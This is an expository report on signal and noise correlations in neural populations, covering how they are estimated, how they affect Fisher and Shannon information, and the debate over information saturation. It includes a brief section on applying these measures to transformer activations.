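# Signal correlations and noise correlations as tools for reading neural network computation

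## What signal and noise correlations are and how they are measured

Signal correlation and noise correlation describe two ways in which the activity of a pair of neurons can vary together. To measure both, a researcher records the two neurons at once while showing an animal several stimuli, such as striped patterns at different angles, many times each. Each presentation is a trial, and on every trial the researcher counts the spikes (the brief electrical pulses by which neurons signal) that each neuron fires within a set window of time. These counts vary from stimulus to stimulus, and from trial to trial even when the stimulus is the same. Signal correlation measures whether the stimuli that raise one neuron's average count also raise the other's. Noise correlation measures whether, when the stimulus stays the same, the two neurons tend to fire more than their averages on the same trials.

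Neuroscientists use signal and noise correlations to study how much a population of neurons encodes about a stimulus and which neurons work together. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, including those behind today's chatbots, have similar questions and could use the same measures. How well the measures apply to these networks depends on exactly what the analyst averages and what stays fixed.

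### Definitions and origins

The usual starting point is what Averbeck, Latham and Pouget (2006), in *Neural correlations, population coding and computation*, call the "tuning curve plus noise" model. A neuron's tuning curve is its average response to each stimulus, taken over many presentations. The noise is the scatter of single trials around that curve. Write r₁ for the spike count of neuron 1 on some trial, m₁ for its average count for the stimulus shown on that trial, and e₁ for what remains:

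r₁ = m₁ + e₁

and likewise r₂ = m₂ + e₂ for neuron 2. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their own means, and a correlation is a covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The three correlations are then

signal correlation = Cov(m₁, m₂) / √(Var(m₁) · Var(m₂))

noise correlation = Cov(e₁, e₂) / √(Var(e₁) · Var(e₂))

total correlation = Cov(r₁, r₂) / √(Var(r₁) · Var(r₂))

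The signal correlation is computed across stimuli, using the two neurons' average responses to each stimulus. The noise correlation is computed across trials, after subtracting those averages. The total correlation is computed across all trials of all stimuli without subtracting the averages, so it includes both kinds of covariation. The signal correlation is typically positive for two neurons that prefer similar angles and negative for two with dissimilar tuning. The tuning curves alone do not determine the sign of the noise correlation.

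These formulas also apply to measurements other than the spikes of neurons. Mazzoni, Panzeri and colleagues (2008), in *Encoding of Naturalistic Stimuli by Local Field Potential Spectra*, simulated a patch of visual cortex with 5,000 model neurons and applied both definitions to pairs of frequencies in the patch's summed electrical signal. For frequencies between 30 and 100 Hz, the signal correlation averaged 0.71, meaning that these frequencies responded similarly to the strength of the input. This report therefore uses "unit" for any one measured element of a network and "condition" for whatever the analyst holds fixed across repeats, which is the stimulus in most brain experiments.

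The distinction between signal and noise correlations goes back to recordings from monkeys in the early 1990s. Timothy Gawne and Barry Richmond (1993) studied how independent the messages of neighbouring neurons were in the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. At least 61% of the pairs appeared to share connections. They reasoned that if such neighbours also had identical tuning, their noise would be so strongly correlated that downstream neurons could not distinguish it from the signal. Ehud Zohary, Michael Shadlen and William Newsome (1994) then measured neighbouring neurons in area MT, which responds to visual motion. The spike counts were only weakly correlated, but strongly enough to limit what the brain can gain by averaging over many neurons.

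### Why the two parts add up

The covariance between two units over all the data is exactly the sum of a part between conditions and a part within conditions. Statisticians know this as the law of total covariance, and the proof takes a few lines. Substituting r₁ = m₁ + e₁ and r₂ = m₂ + e₂ and multiplying out gives four terms:

Cov(r₁, r₂) = Cov(m₁, m₂) + Cov(m₁, e₂) + Cov(e₁, m₂) + Cov(e₁, e₂)

The two mixed terms are zero. Within any one condition m₁ is a constant, and e₂ averages to zero there because the subtraction of the condition's mean made it so. Their product therefore averages to zero in every condition, and so it does overall. The last term is the average, over conditions, of the covariance that the two units show while the condition stays the same. With C for the condition and E for an average over conditions, this leaves

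Cov(r₁, r₂) = Cov(m₁, m₂) + E[Cov(r₁, r₂ | C)]

Total covariance equals the covariance of the condition means plus the average within-condition covariance. The same equation holds for a whole population, where each term is a matrix with one row and one column per unit.

The law holds even if the noise is larger in some conditions than in others, is not normally distributed, or does not come from a random process. But it averages the within-condition covariance over conditions, so covariances of opposite sign can cancel. If two units are positively correlated when one stimulus is present and equally strongly negatively correlated when another is, the average is zero even though the units covary in both conditions. Averbeck and colleagues describe such a case, in which each neuron's mean response is the same for both stimuli but the noise correlation between the two neurons has opposite signs.

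A small example shows why the split is worth making. Four stimuli are equally likely, and two neurons respond to them with these average counts:

| Stimulus | Mean, neuron 1 | Mean, neuron 2 | Deviation, neuron 1 | Deviation, neuron 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | −3 | −1 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 2 | −1 | −3 | 3 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Both neurons average 5 overall, and the table shows deviations from that average. The average product of the two neurons' deviations is the signal covariance, 3. Each neuron's squared deviations average (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5, so each has a signal variance of 5, and the signal correlation is 3/5 = 0.6. Suppose that, for every stimulus, each neuron's count has a trial-to-trial variance of 5 and the two neurons' trial-to-trial deviations have a covariance of −1. The noise correlation is then −1/5 = −0.2. By the law of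 total covariance, the total covariance is 3 − 1 = 2. Each neuron's total variance is 5 + 5 = 10, so the total correlation is 2/10 = 0.2.

The two neurons are rather similarly tuned, but their responses tend to vary in opposite directions when the stimulus is fixed. Somebody who saw only the 0.2 would conclude that they are weakly and positively related. The same 0.2 could equally have come from a signal correlation of 0.2 and a noise correlation of 0.2, or from a signal correlation of −0.2 and a noise correlation of 0.6.

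Covariances add, whereas correlations need weights before they do. If f₁ and f₂ are the fractions of each neuron's variance that the stimulus accounts for, then

total correlation = √(f₁f₂) · signal correlation + √((1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)) · noise correlation

In the example, both fractions are one half, so the total correlation is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.2. Some papers include the weights in the definitions. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* (Ding, Lee and colleagues, 2024) divides both the stimulus part and the noise part by the total variance, so that the two sum to the total correlation. Under this convention, the example has a stimulus correlation of 0.3 and a noise correlation of −0.1. Both conventions are valid, but a reader comparing numbers across papers has to check which one each paper uses.

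### Estimating them from data

In *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels*, Yu, Stirman and colleagues (2026) measured signal and noise correlations for more than a million pairs of neurons in the visual cortex of 24 mice. The mice watched 72 drifting gratings that differed in direction, stripe width and speed. For the signal correlation, Yu and colleagues correlated the two neurons' average responses to the 72 gratings. For the noise correlation, they subtracted each neuron's average response to a grating from its response on each trial with that grating, then correlated the two neurons' residuals across all trials of all 72 gratings.

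For the last step, *Interpretation of correlated neural variability from models of feed-forward and recurrent circuits* (Pernice and da Silveira, 2018) instead computes a separate noise correlation for each stimulus and then averages these coefficients. The two methods agree when the noise has the same variances and covariance in every condition, but can otherwise give different results. Suppose both neurons have noise variance 9 and noise covariance 4.5 for one stimulus, and variance 1 and covariance −0.5 for another. The separate coefficients are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. Pooling the residuals gives 4/10 = 0.4, because the noisier condition has more weight. Such differences in noise variance are plausible because the variance of a neuron's spike count tends to grow with its mean.

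A measured noise correlation will never be exactly zero, even for two unrelated neurons, so researchers create a baseline by shuffling trials. Within each condition, they randomly reorder each neuron's trials independently of the other's. This preserves the signal correlation and each neuron's tuning curve and variability, but it breaks the pairing of responses that happened at the same moment, which removes the noise correlation except for what arises by chance. In the four-stimulus example, shuffling would raise the total correlation from 0.2 to 0.3. Yu and colleagues found noise correlations that were small on average (about 0.012 for two neurons in the same area and 0.006 for neurons in different areas), yet the average across a population was typically 5 to 20 times larger than in shuffled data. Their averages are reliable, since the margin of error on the mean was already down to 0.008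 with 100 pairs. Their estimates for single pairs are much less reliable. When they computed each pair's noise correlation twice, from different random halves of the trials, one set of values explained only about 53% of the variance in the other.

Too few trials also cause a subtler problem, in which noise leaks into the signal. An average over a handful of trials still contains some noise, and if that noise is correlated between two neurons, so are the averages. Kay, Prince and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling signal and noise in neural responses through generative modeling*, give the size of the effect. With t trials per condition, the covariance of the trial averages is

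signal covariance + noise covariance / t

With a large set of stimuli, the variances and covariances of the example above, and four trials per stimulus, the trial averages would have a covariance of 3 − 0.25 = 2.75 and variances of 5 + 1.25 = 6.25. The apparent signal correlation would be 0.44, compared with a true value of 0.6. With 40 trials per stimulus, it would be 0.58. If the neurons did not respond to the stimuli at all, the averages would have a correlation of −0.2 regardless of the number of trials, because averaging shrinks the noise covariance and the noise variance by the same factor.

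Kay and colleagues found this problem in brain scans of people who viewed natural photographs three times each. They took the responses of a face-responsive region of the visual cortex and scrambled them across all pictures and viewings, so that no true signal could remain. Plain averaging still produced a structured "signal" covariance, made of leftover noise. This noise also changes conclusions about how rich a region's code is. Kay and colleagues computed effective dimensionality, roughly the number of independent directions in which the responses vary. It was between 4 and 10 for the averaged data, depending on the person, and between 2 and 4 after they removed the noise.

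Kay and colleagues estimate the noise covariance from the residuals, divide it by t, and subtract it from the covariance of the averages. An older method splits the trials in half and correlates one unit's averages from the first half with the other unit's averages from the second, because only the signal repeats across halves. In their simulations the two methods did about equally well, except that a further statistical correction improved theirs when data were scarce. With 50 conditions, adding trials improved the estimate of signal covariance only up to a ceiling. With five trials per condition, adding conditions kept improving the estimate until it was nearly perfect. For estimating these covariances, many conditions with a few repeats each therefore work better than a few conditions with many repeats.

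The noise estimate is also biased. The mean response is computed from the same few trials it is subtracted from, so the residuals come out too small. With t trials, pooled residual variances and covariances are only (t − 1)/t of their true size unless the analyst corrects the divisor. Schulz, Sahani and Carandini (2015), in *Five key factors determining pairwise correlations in visual cortex*, warn that this inflates noise correlations, because the noise variance is in the denominator. That seems too strong as a general rule, since a covariance computed from the same residuals shrinks by the same factor and the two cancel. The bias does affect covariances themselves, and methods that correct only one of the two quantities. In practice, scatter in the estimates is the larger problem. Rupasinghe, Francis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct extraction of signal and noise correlations from two-photon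 calcium imaging*, simulated eight neurons with known correlations. With 20 trials, the conventional formulas gave considerable errors even when applied to the exact spike times. With 1,000 trials the estimates were much better, but hardly any animal experiment has that many trials per stimulus.

Even a perfect estimate of the correlation between two neurons depends on factors that have little to do with the relation between them. In *Measuring and interpreting neuronal correlations*, Cohen and Kohn (2011) traced much of the disagreement in the literature to response strength, the length of the counting window, the method of assigning spikes to neurons and the animal's internal state. Schulz and colleagues list published averages from 0.001 to about 0.35 for the primary visual cortex alone.

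Their own data, from 22,705 pairs of neurons in anaesthetised cats, show how strong two of these influences can be. Noise correlations ranged from about −0.025 to 0.1 when they counted spikes in 20-millisecond windows, and from −0.1 to 0.3 in 500-millisecond windows. The average rose at least tenfold as the windows lengthened. Short windows miss much of the covariation because two neurons whose firing rises and falls together over half a second need not fire within the same few milliseconds. Correlations were also higher in pairs that fired more, plausibly because when a neuron rarely reaches its firing threshold, its spikes reflect little of the input it shares with others. In the mice of Yu and colleagues, firing rate explained only about 2% of the differences between pairs, so the strength of this effect varies between preparations. Even so, a difference in noise correlation between two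 groups of neurons is hard to interpret without checking that the groups fire at similar rates and that the counting windows match.

### What counts as noise

Noise here means the variation in responses that the condition does not explain. Some of it comes from the electronics or from head movements, but some is brain activity unrelated to the stimulus, which a better instrument would not remove. Kay and colleagues mention that noise may reflect cognitive processes outside the experimenter's control. Part of it is also predictable, as Yu and colleagues found in quietly awake mice. Pupil measurements, which track alertness, accounted for about 3.5% of the variance of single-trial activity, and the activity of nearby neurons predicted roughly another 6%.

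What counts as noise also depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, distinguish internal noise, which remains when the stimulus is identical, from external noise, which comes from the world. If the task is to judge the angle of a pattern, and the pattern's contrast and position also vary from trial to trial, those variations change the neurons' responses even when the angle is the same. They are noise relative to the angle, even though they are visible on the screen. Changes like these, which alter the input but not the condition, are called nuisance variation.

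Extending the four-stimulus example shows that the division between signal and noise correlations depends on which variables the experimenter tracks. Suppose that on a random half of the trials the animal attends to the left, which adds one spike to neuron 1 and removes one from neuron 2, and that on the other half it attends to the right, with the opposite effect. These shifts produce a covariance of −1, which accounts for all the noise covariance in the example. An experimenter who does not track attention reports a signal correlation of 0.6 and a noise correlation of −0.2. One who does track it can define eight conditions, one for each combination of stimulus and direction of attention. The signal covariance is then 3 − 1 = 2 and the signal variance 5 + 1 = 6, so the signal correlation falls to 0.33 and the noise correlation becomes zero. The total correlation is 0.2 in both analyses because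 the neurons' responses are the same.

### Recording from a transformer

The artificial networks that matter most here are transformers, the design behind current large language models. A fixed procedure first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer adds to the vector at every token position.

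A layer's two main parts are its attention heads and its artificial neurons. An attention head at one position computes how relevant each earlier position is, takes a weighted average of information from those positions, and writes the result into the vector at its own position. For example, a head can give a pronoun's vector information about the name the pronoun refers to. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector at its position, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, and adds its contribution back to the same vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. A run from input text to output probabilities is called a forward pass, and the numbers computed along the way are the model's activations.

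Recording activations from a model is easier than recording from a brain. A researcher writes a set of prompts, runs each through the model, and saves the activations of chosen units at chosen token positions. A unit may be an artificial neuron, an attention head or a learned feature, which is a pattern across many neurons that a separate algorithm has extracted. A neuron yields one number per position, but a head yields a vector, which the researcher must reduce to a single number, such as its length, before applying the formulas above. The result is a table with a row for each prompt, or each token of each prompt, and a column for each unit. Rows from neighbouring tokens of one text are not independent, so a million rows may amount to far fewer independent observations.

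A correlation between two columns of such a table is a total correlation. To split it, the researcher has to group the rows into conditions, with several different rows in each. Running one prompt twice adds nothing, because a model with fixed weights returns the same activations for the same input. The researcher can instead use a prompt ensemble, which is a set of prompts with several variants per condition, such as fifty questions in ten wordings each. The average over each question's ten wordings takes the place of the tuning curve, and the scatter around it gives a within-condition covariance. Leakage occurs here too, since with ten independently chosen wordings per question, a tenth of the within-condition covariance remains in the covariance of the averages.

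## What shared noise does to the information in a population

The simplest way to read a noisy population is to average it. If N neurons respond to a stimulus in the same way and their noise is independent, averaging their spike counts divides the noise variance by N, so a large enough population gives an almost noiseless reading. Positive noise correlations put a floor under that variance. Suppose that each neuron's noise has variance v and that every pair of neurons has a noise correlation of c. The variance of the summed counts then consists of N variances of size v and N(N − 1) covariances of size cv. Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², which gives

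variance of the average = v(1 + (N − 1)c) / N

As N grows, the variance of the average approaches cv instead of zero. With c = 0.1, averaging 100 neurons reduces the variance to 0.109v, about the same as averaging nine independent neurons. Averaging a thousand is equivalent to averaging 9.9 independent neurons, and adding more can never raise that figure above ten. Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke (2021), in *The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations*, point out that the gains start to fade when the population reaches about 1/c neurons. By their formula, the 101st neuron in this example adds less than a hundredth of what an independent neuron would.

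Zohary, Shadlen and Newsome (1994), in *Correlated neuronal discharge rate and its implications for psychophysical performance*, used this effect to address why single neurons often detect subtle changes in a stimulus about as well as a trained observer does. If the brain pools many such neurons, the observer should do much better than any one of them. They measured weak noise correlations in area MT, with an average of 0.12. By the formula above, a pool with that correlation is worth at most about eight independent neurons, so the observer would be at best about three times as precise as a single neuron.

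The formula assumes that all the neurons respond alike and that the readout is a plain average. Real neurons differ in their tuning, and a readout can subtract one neuron's response from another's, which may cancel the noise they share.

### When correlated noise hurts and when it helps

We can plot two neurons' responses with one point per trial, putting neuron 1's spike count on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical axis. Trials with the same stimulus form a cloud around the two average counts, and a positive noise correlation stretches this cloud along the rising diagonal. A second stimulus produces a second cloud, and the more the clouds overlap, the harder it is to tell from a single trial which stimulus the animal saw.

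If both neurons respond more strongly to the second stimulus, its cloud of responses lies further up the rising diagonal. The positive correlation stretches both clouds along that diagonal, so they overlap more than they would with independent noise. If neuron 1 responds more strongly to the second stimulus and neuron 2 more weakly, the clouds are separated along the falling diagonal. The correlation narrows them in that direction, so they overlap less than they would with independent noise.

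Suppose two neurons each have a noise variance of 1 and their noise correlation is c. A standard measure of how well a readout separates two stimuli is the squared change in its average output divided by its noise variance. If both neurons' average counts rise by 1, the best readout adds the counts. The sum changes by 2 and has a noise variance of 2(1 + c), so the measure is 4/(2(1 + c)) = 2/(1 + c). If one average rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the best readout subtracts one count from the other, and the measure is 2/(1 − c). If only neuron 1's average changes, again by 1, the best readout subtracts c times neuron 2's count from neuron 1's, and the measure is 1/(1 − c²).

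| Change in average counts | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rise by 1 | 2 | 1.33 | 4 |
| Neuron 1 rises by 1, neuron 2 falls by 1 | 2 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Only neuron 1 rises by 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

A noise correlation of 0.5 reduces the pair's discriminability by a third in the first row and doubles it in the second. In the third row, neuron 2 does not respond to the change of stimulus, but it still helps because its count can be used to estimate part of the noise in neuron 1.

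As a general rule for pairs of neurons, Averbeck and colleagues state that noise correlations reduce information when they have the same sign as the signal correlation and increase it when the signs differ. They have no effect in some intermediate cases, such as when the noise correlation is 0.5 and neuron 2's average response rises 0.27 times as much as neuron 1's. The noise correlation alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a pair of neurons carries more or less information than two independent ones would.

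Researchers can measure the effect by comparing the information in the recorded responses before and after shuffling. Averbeck and colleagues review such comparisons for pairs of neurons in the whisker area of rats and in the visual, prefrontal and touch areas of monkeys. Shuffling increased the information in some cases and reduced it in others, but the differences were small. One of these experiments tested the idea that neurons fire in synchrony to signal that they are responding to the same object. Shuffling destroys synchrony, but it removed little of the information about which features belonged together.

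### Measuring information in a large population

Small effects in pairs do not guarantee small effects in populations. To study populations, most of the work below uses linear Fisher information, which measures how well a linear readout can tell two nearby stimuli apart. A linear readout multiplies each neuron's response by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Let s be the stimulus, such as the angle of a striped pattern, and let f′ be the list of the slopes of all the tuning curves at s, that is, how much each neuron's average response changes per degree. As a vector, this list points in the direction in which the signal moves the population. With Σ for the noise covariance matrix at s, the linear Fisher information is

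I = f′ᵀ Σ⁻¹ f′

*Robust information propagation through noisy neural circuits* (Zylberberg, Pouget and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the precision of the best linear estimate of s, where precision is one divided by the mean squared error. For instance, an information of 4 per square degree corresponds to a typical error of half a degree. If the neurons' noise is independent, the formula reduces to a sum over neurons of squared slope divided by noise variance, so information grows in proportion to the number of neurons.

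When the noise is correlated, it helps to describe it by its principal directions, which are the axes of the noise cloud in a space with one dimension per neuron. If the noise has variance λᵢ along the i-th axis, and that axis makes an angle θᵢ with f′, then

I = Σᵢ |f′|² cos²θᵢ / λᵢ

where Σᵢ means a sum over all the axes. Noise along an axis at right angles to f′ has no effect, however large it is. The part of the signal that lies along quiet axes contributes the most.

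Averbeck and colleagues used Fisher information to show that the effect of weak correlations grows with population size. They simulated neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves, in which similarly tuned neurons had the strongest noise correlations, up to 0.1. These correlations changed the information in a pair of neurons by less than 1%, but reduced it by a factor of almost 25 in a population of a few thousand. Negative correlations of just −0.005 raised the information well above that of independent neurons. Estimating a population's information from neurons recorded one at a time, as if their noise were independent, could therefore give a value that is far too high or too low.

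### Noise that more neurons cannot remove

In that simulation, the information levelled off as the population grew. To see what causes this in general, suppose that on each trial the whole population responds as if the stimulus differed slightly from its true value, as it would if the error arose in the eye. Let this error have a variance of ε. It shifts each neuron's response by the error times that neuron's slope, which adds ε times the product of the two slopes to the covariance of every pair. If Σ₀ is the covariance of all the other noise, the full noise covariance is

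Σ = Σ₀ + ε f′f′ᵀ

Let I₀ = f′ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ f′ be the information that the population would have without the shared error. Multiplying Σ by Σ₀⁻¹f′ gives f′ + ε f′(f′ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ f′), which equals (1 + εI₀) f′. It follows that Σ⁻¹f′ = Σ₀⁻¹f′ / (1 + εI₀), and multiplying both sides by f′ᵀ gives the result:

I = I₀ / (1 + εI₀)

However large I₀ becomes, I cannot exceed 1/ε. The same equation can be written as 1/I = 1/I₀ + ε, so the error variance of the best readout is the sum of 1/I₀, which shrinks as neurons join the population, and ε, which does not. Neuroscientists call noise of this kind information-limiting correlations, or differential correlations, because it is proportional to the product of the derivatives of the tuning curves. No readout can remove it, since it changes the population's activity exactly as a real change in the stimulus would.

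These correlations can be very hard to detect in pairs of neurons. For example, suppose the shared error has a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so that ε = 4, and each neuron's spike count has a variance of 10 and changes by 0.2 spikes per degree. Two neurons with rising tuning curves then have an extra covariance of 4 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.16, or a correlation of 0.016. If one curve rises and the other falls, the correlation is −0.016. In a population with equal numbers of rising and falling curves, the average noise correlation would be close to zero. Yet if the rest of the noise is independent, about 60 of these neurons have half the information that an infinite number would have.

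### The dispute over saturation

Averbeck and colleagues point out that information about a stimulus must eventually level off as neurons are added, because the cortex cannot contain more of it than the eye supplies. It is still unknown how many neurons it takes to reach the limit, and whether the limit is well below what the eye supplies. Testing this requires recording hundreds or thousands of neurons at once.

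For *Fundamental bounds on the fidelity of sensory cortical coding*, Rumyantsev, Lecoq and colleagues (2020) built a microscope that could film neurons across a mouse's primary visual cortex. The neurons contained a protein that glows more brightly when they are active. Five awake mice watched moving stripes tilted 30 degrees to one side or the other. The analysis used 217 to 332 trials per stimulus and 1,031 to 2,191 neurons per mouse. Noise correlations averaged 0.06. The squared discriminability of the two stimuli, which is closely related to Fisher information, stopped rising at about 1,000 neurons, but in shuffled data it kept rising in proportion to the number of neurons.

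Rumyantsev and colleagues then looked for the noise that limited the information. Two or three noise directions had variances that grew in proportion to the number of neurons, as expected of information-limiting noise. The largest was about ten times as strong as any other, but it was almost perpendicular to the signal and so removed little information. The limit came mainly from the third largest. A readout that ignored correlations did nearly as well as the best linear one, which fits the theory, because a readout cannot remove information-limiting noise even when it takes correlations into account. In five other mice, the researchers used stripes tilted by 6 degrees and estimated that the limit would let a mouse distinguish tilts of about ±2.4 degrees. Estimates from behaviour gave ±2.3 degrees, though the researchers say the agreement is probably a coincidence.

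Recordings from monkeys gave a similar result. In *Information-Limiting Correlations in Large Neural Populations* (2020), Ramon Bartolo and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys making eye movements. The noise correlations averaged only about 0.001, but information still grew much more slowly than the number of neurons. When shuffling removed these correlations, information grew in proportion to the number of neurons.

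Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, had fewer neurons and relied on extrapolation. They recorded 273 to 386 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex of four mice, which watched faint stripes drifting in eight directions. About a third of the neurons had no appreciable tuning, but the researchers kept them, since an untuned neuron can help in the way the last row of the table shows. If I₀ grows by a fixed amount k per neuron, the equation for information-limiting correlations becomes

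1/I = 1/(kN) + ε

A plot of 1/I against 1/N should then be a straight line, and the point where it meets the vertical axis gives ε. The measured points lay almost exactly on straight lines, which met the vertical axis clearly above zero. Kafashan and colleagues estimated that tens of thousands of neurons would carry 95% of the information available from an infinite population with the same statistics, and the mouse's primary visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of neurons.

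They also checked whether a few especially informative neurons were responsible for the redundancy. When they picked the neurons that best distinguished one pair of directions, about 30% of the neurons carried 90% of the recorded information about that pair, but only about 55% of the information about a neighbouring pair. For all directions together, the best selection they found needed about as many neurons as a random one. The redundancy was therefore spread across the population.

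Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, used much larger recordings and reached a different conclusion. They reanalysed another group's data from five mice that had watched still stripes at angles between 43 and 47 degrees, with 17,631 to 21,469 neurons recorded per mouse. They split the trials at 45 degrees and tested how well the two sets of trials could be distinguished using different numbers of neurons.

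Their argument starts from the sum over noise directions given above. In a random sample of N neurons, |f′|² grows in proportion to N, because it is a sum of N squared slopes. A noise direction can therefore hold its share of the information down only if its variance also grows in proportion to N. In the mouse data, the variances of the largest noise directions, ranked from i = 1 downwards, followed

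λᵢ ∝ N / i^(1+α)

so they did grow in proportion to N, but they also fell off with rank. The alignment of each noise direction with the signal followed a second power law:

cos²θᵢ ∝ λᵢ^γ

The larger γ is, the more the signal is concentrated in the noisiest directions. Putting both laws into the sum, the factors of N cancel, and the direction of rank i contributes an amount proportional to 1/i^p, with p = (1 + α)(γ − 1). Larger samples have more directions, so the question becomes whether this sum stays finite as more and more terms join it. It does only if p is greater than 1, which requires

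γ > (2 + α) / (1 + α)

In one mouse, α was 0.164, so the critical value of γ was 1.86. The measured γ was 1.415, well below that value, so the sum grows without limit, roughly as N^0.52. Ten times as many neurons would provide 3.3 times as much information, compared with ten times for independent neurons. In the other four mice, γ was also below its critical value.

Moosavi and colleagues have two main objections to the earlier studies. First, Rumyantsev and colleagues had reduced their data to the five dimensions that best separated the stimuli. That method produced a plateau even for simulated neurons whose information grew without limit, because it discarded the many directions with little noise that each contribute a little information. Second, a saturating curve can fit a limited range of population sizes well even if information has no limit, because I₀ may grow in many ways and ε is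 unknown.

The first objection considerably weakens the case for a plateau at 1,000 neurons. The second applies to Kafashan and colleagues, who compared their saturating curve with a model in which information grows in proportion to N, but not with one in which it grows more slowly and never stops. The straight lines in their plot are evidence against a simple square-root law for the first few hundred neurons, since such a law would produce a curve there. But the growth law of Moosavi and colleagues describes large populations, so both results can be right.

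The evidence for unlimited growth is also an extrapolation. Moosavi and colleagues estimated γ from samples of 1,000 to 2,500 neurons and assumed that the same power laws hold for larger numbers. Correcting for the limited number of trials changed the averages across mice to α = 0.10 and γ = 1.26. These values still imply growth without limit, but with an exponent of about 0.7, so the rate of growth is much less certain than its direction. Moosavi and colleagues also prove that if information levels off as a researcher samples more neurons from one fixed population, the noise must contain a differential correlation. A small enough one could go undetected in any finite sample. They also accept that their theory leaves out the limits set by the eye and by the number of neurons in the visual cortex.

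It seems well established that correlated noise makes these populations redundant, meaning that each further neuron adds less information than an independent one would. The recordings that included a shuffled comparison show this without extrapolation. It is still unknown whether a hard limit exists in the cortex itself, and at what size. The answer may differ between experiments, because their stimuli ranged from stripes 60 degrees apart to stripes within a few degrees of each other.

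### Redundancy that grows with learning

Liu, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *Task learning increases information redundancy of neural responses in macaque visual cortex*, found that redundancy rose with learning, although learning might be expected to reduce shared noise if that noise limits information. They trained two monkeys to judge whether flickering noise patterns were oriented at 0 or 90 degrees in one task, and at 45 or 135 degrees in the other. Over weeks of training, electrodes in area V4, a middle stage of visual processing, recorded an average of 34 units per session in one monkey and 83 in the other. Liu and colleagues measured redundancy as the linear Fisher information in shuffled data minus that in the real data.

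Redundancy was close to zero at the start of training and rose in both tasks in both monkeys. It was higher when an animal had learned a task better (rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.74). By the end, about half of the average unit's information was redundant. Average noise correlations did not change consistently. Redundancy can rise without changing them consistently because information-limiting correlations are only a small part of the total and can be positive or negative. Earlier studies that reported falling average correlations during learning may therefore have missed this effect.

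The information in the real data rose in three of the four combinations of monkey and task, and the shuffled information rose in all four, so the increase in redundancy did not come from a loss of information. Redundancy can rise this way when neurons share measurements. For example, two neurons might each receive their own measurement of a stimulus, with independent errors of variance 1. Each then has a Fisher information of 1, and together they have 2. If each neuron instead responds to the average of the two measurements, its error variance falls to 1/2 and its information rises to 2. The pair still has 2, because there is no new measurement, but shuffled data would give 4. Redundancy has risen from 0 to 2, and the noise correlation from 0 to 1.

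Liu and colleagues call information-limiting correlations by-products of a process that shares information among neurons. They propose that a visual neuron's activity represents a belief about the image, which combines input from the eye with expectations from elsewhere in the brain. In these tasks, the orientation in one part of the pattern predicts the orientation in the other parts, and the orientation early in a trial predicts what follows. Once the animal has learned this, signals from other neurons become relevant to the belief each neuron represents. The theory also predicts that redundancy should build up during a single trial. In three of the four combinations, it did so over the 1.6 seconds that the pattern was visible, and in the fourth it did so within the first 450 milliseconds.

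When the same monkeys passively viewed patterns at the end of a session, redundancy showed no consistent increase with learning. Liu and colleagues conclude that the sharing depends on active engagement in the task and not on permanent rewiring of the input. But the passive patterns were shorter, lasting only 0.4 seconds, and might have produced less redundancy if it builds up over a trial. Data from two animals and a small sample of V4 are also not enough to determine what happened to the total information in the area. In Liu and colleagues' model, the total fell slightly, while any small group of neurons gained information.

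A gain for small groups matters if the next brain area reads only some of the neurons. Redundancy can also protect information from noise added later. If I₀ is 100 and ε is 0.09, a population has an information of 10. If noise at the next stage then halves I₀ to 50, the information falls only to 9.1. In a population with no shared noise and an I₀ of 10, the same halving would reduce the information to 5. Zylberberg and colleagues simulated two populations with the same 100 tuning curves and the same initial information, and the one with differential correlations kept more of its information when they added noise. But they also found that some redundant codes are still fragile to such noise.

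Correlated spikes may also affect the receiving neuron more than uncorrelated spikes do. Ibáñez-Berganza, Bondanelli and Panzeri (2025), in *Theory of enhanced-by-coincidence neural information transmission*, modelled a neuron that fires when enough input spikes arrive within a short time. Information-limiting correlations in the input made such coincidences more common. The neuron distinguished two stimuli better with correlated input than with uncorrelated input, even though the correlated input contained less information. This happened when input rates were low, the stimuli produced sufficiently different input and the correlations were moderately strong. The result could explain why some experiments have found stronger noise correlations when animals judge correctly than when they make mistakes.

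### Strong correlations and Shannon information

Linear Fisher information concerns small changes around one stimulus. Shannon's mutual information measures how much a response reduces uncertainty about which stimulus occurred, across the whole range of stimuli. Noise correlations can raise one measure without raising the other.

Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues (2024), in *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding*, studied this in the cells that send signals from a rat's retina to its brain. They showed the retina three kinds of film and compared the mutual information of neighbouring cells before and after shuffling. Noise correlations between neighbours were positive for all three. For a flickering checkerboard, signal correlations were also positive, and the noise correlations generally reduced information, as the rule for pairs predicts. For moving discs,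 both correlations were again positive, but the noise correlations were about as strong as the signal correlations, and they increased information.

For a pair of cells with weak correlations, Mahuas and colleagues derive the approximate change in mutual information that noise correlations cause:

change ≈ (a/2) · ρₙ · (ρₙ − βρₛ)

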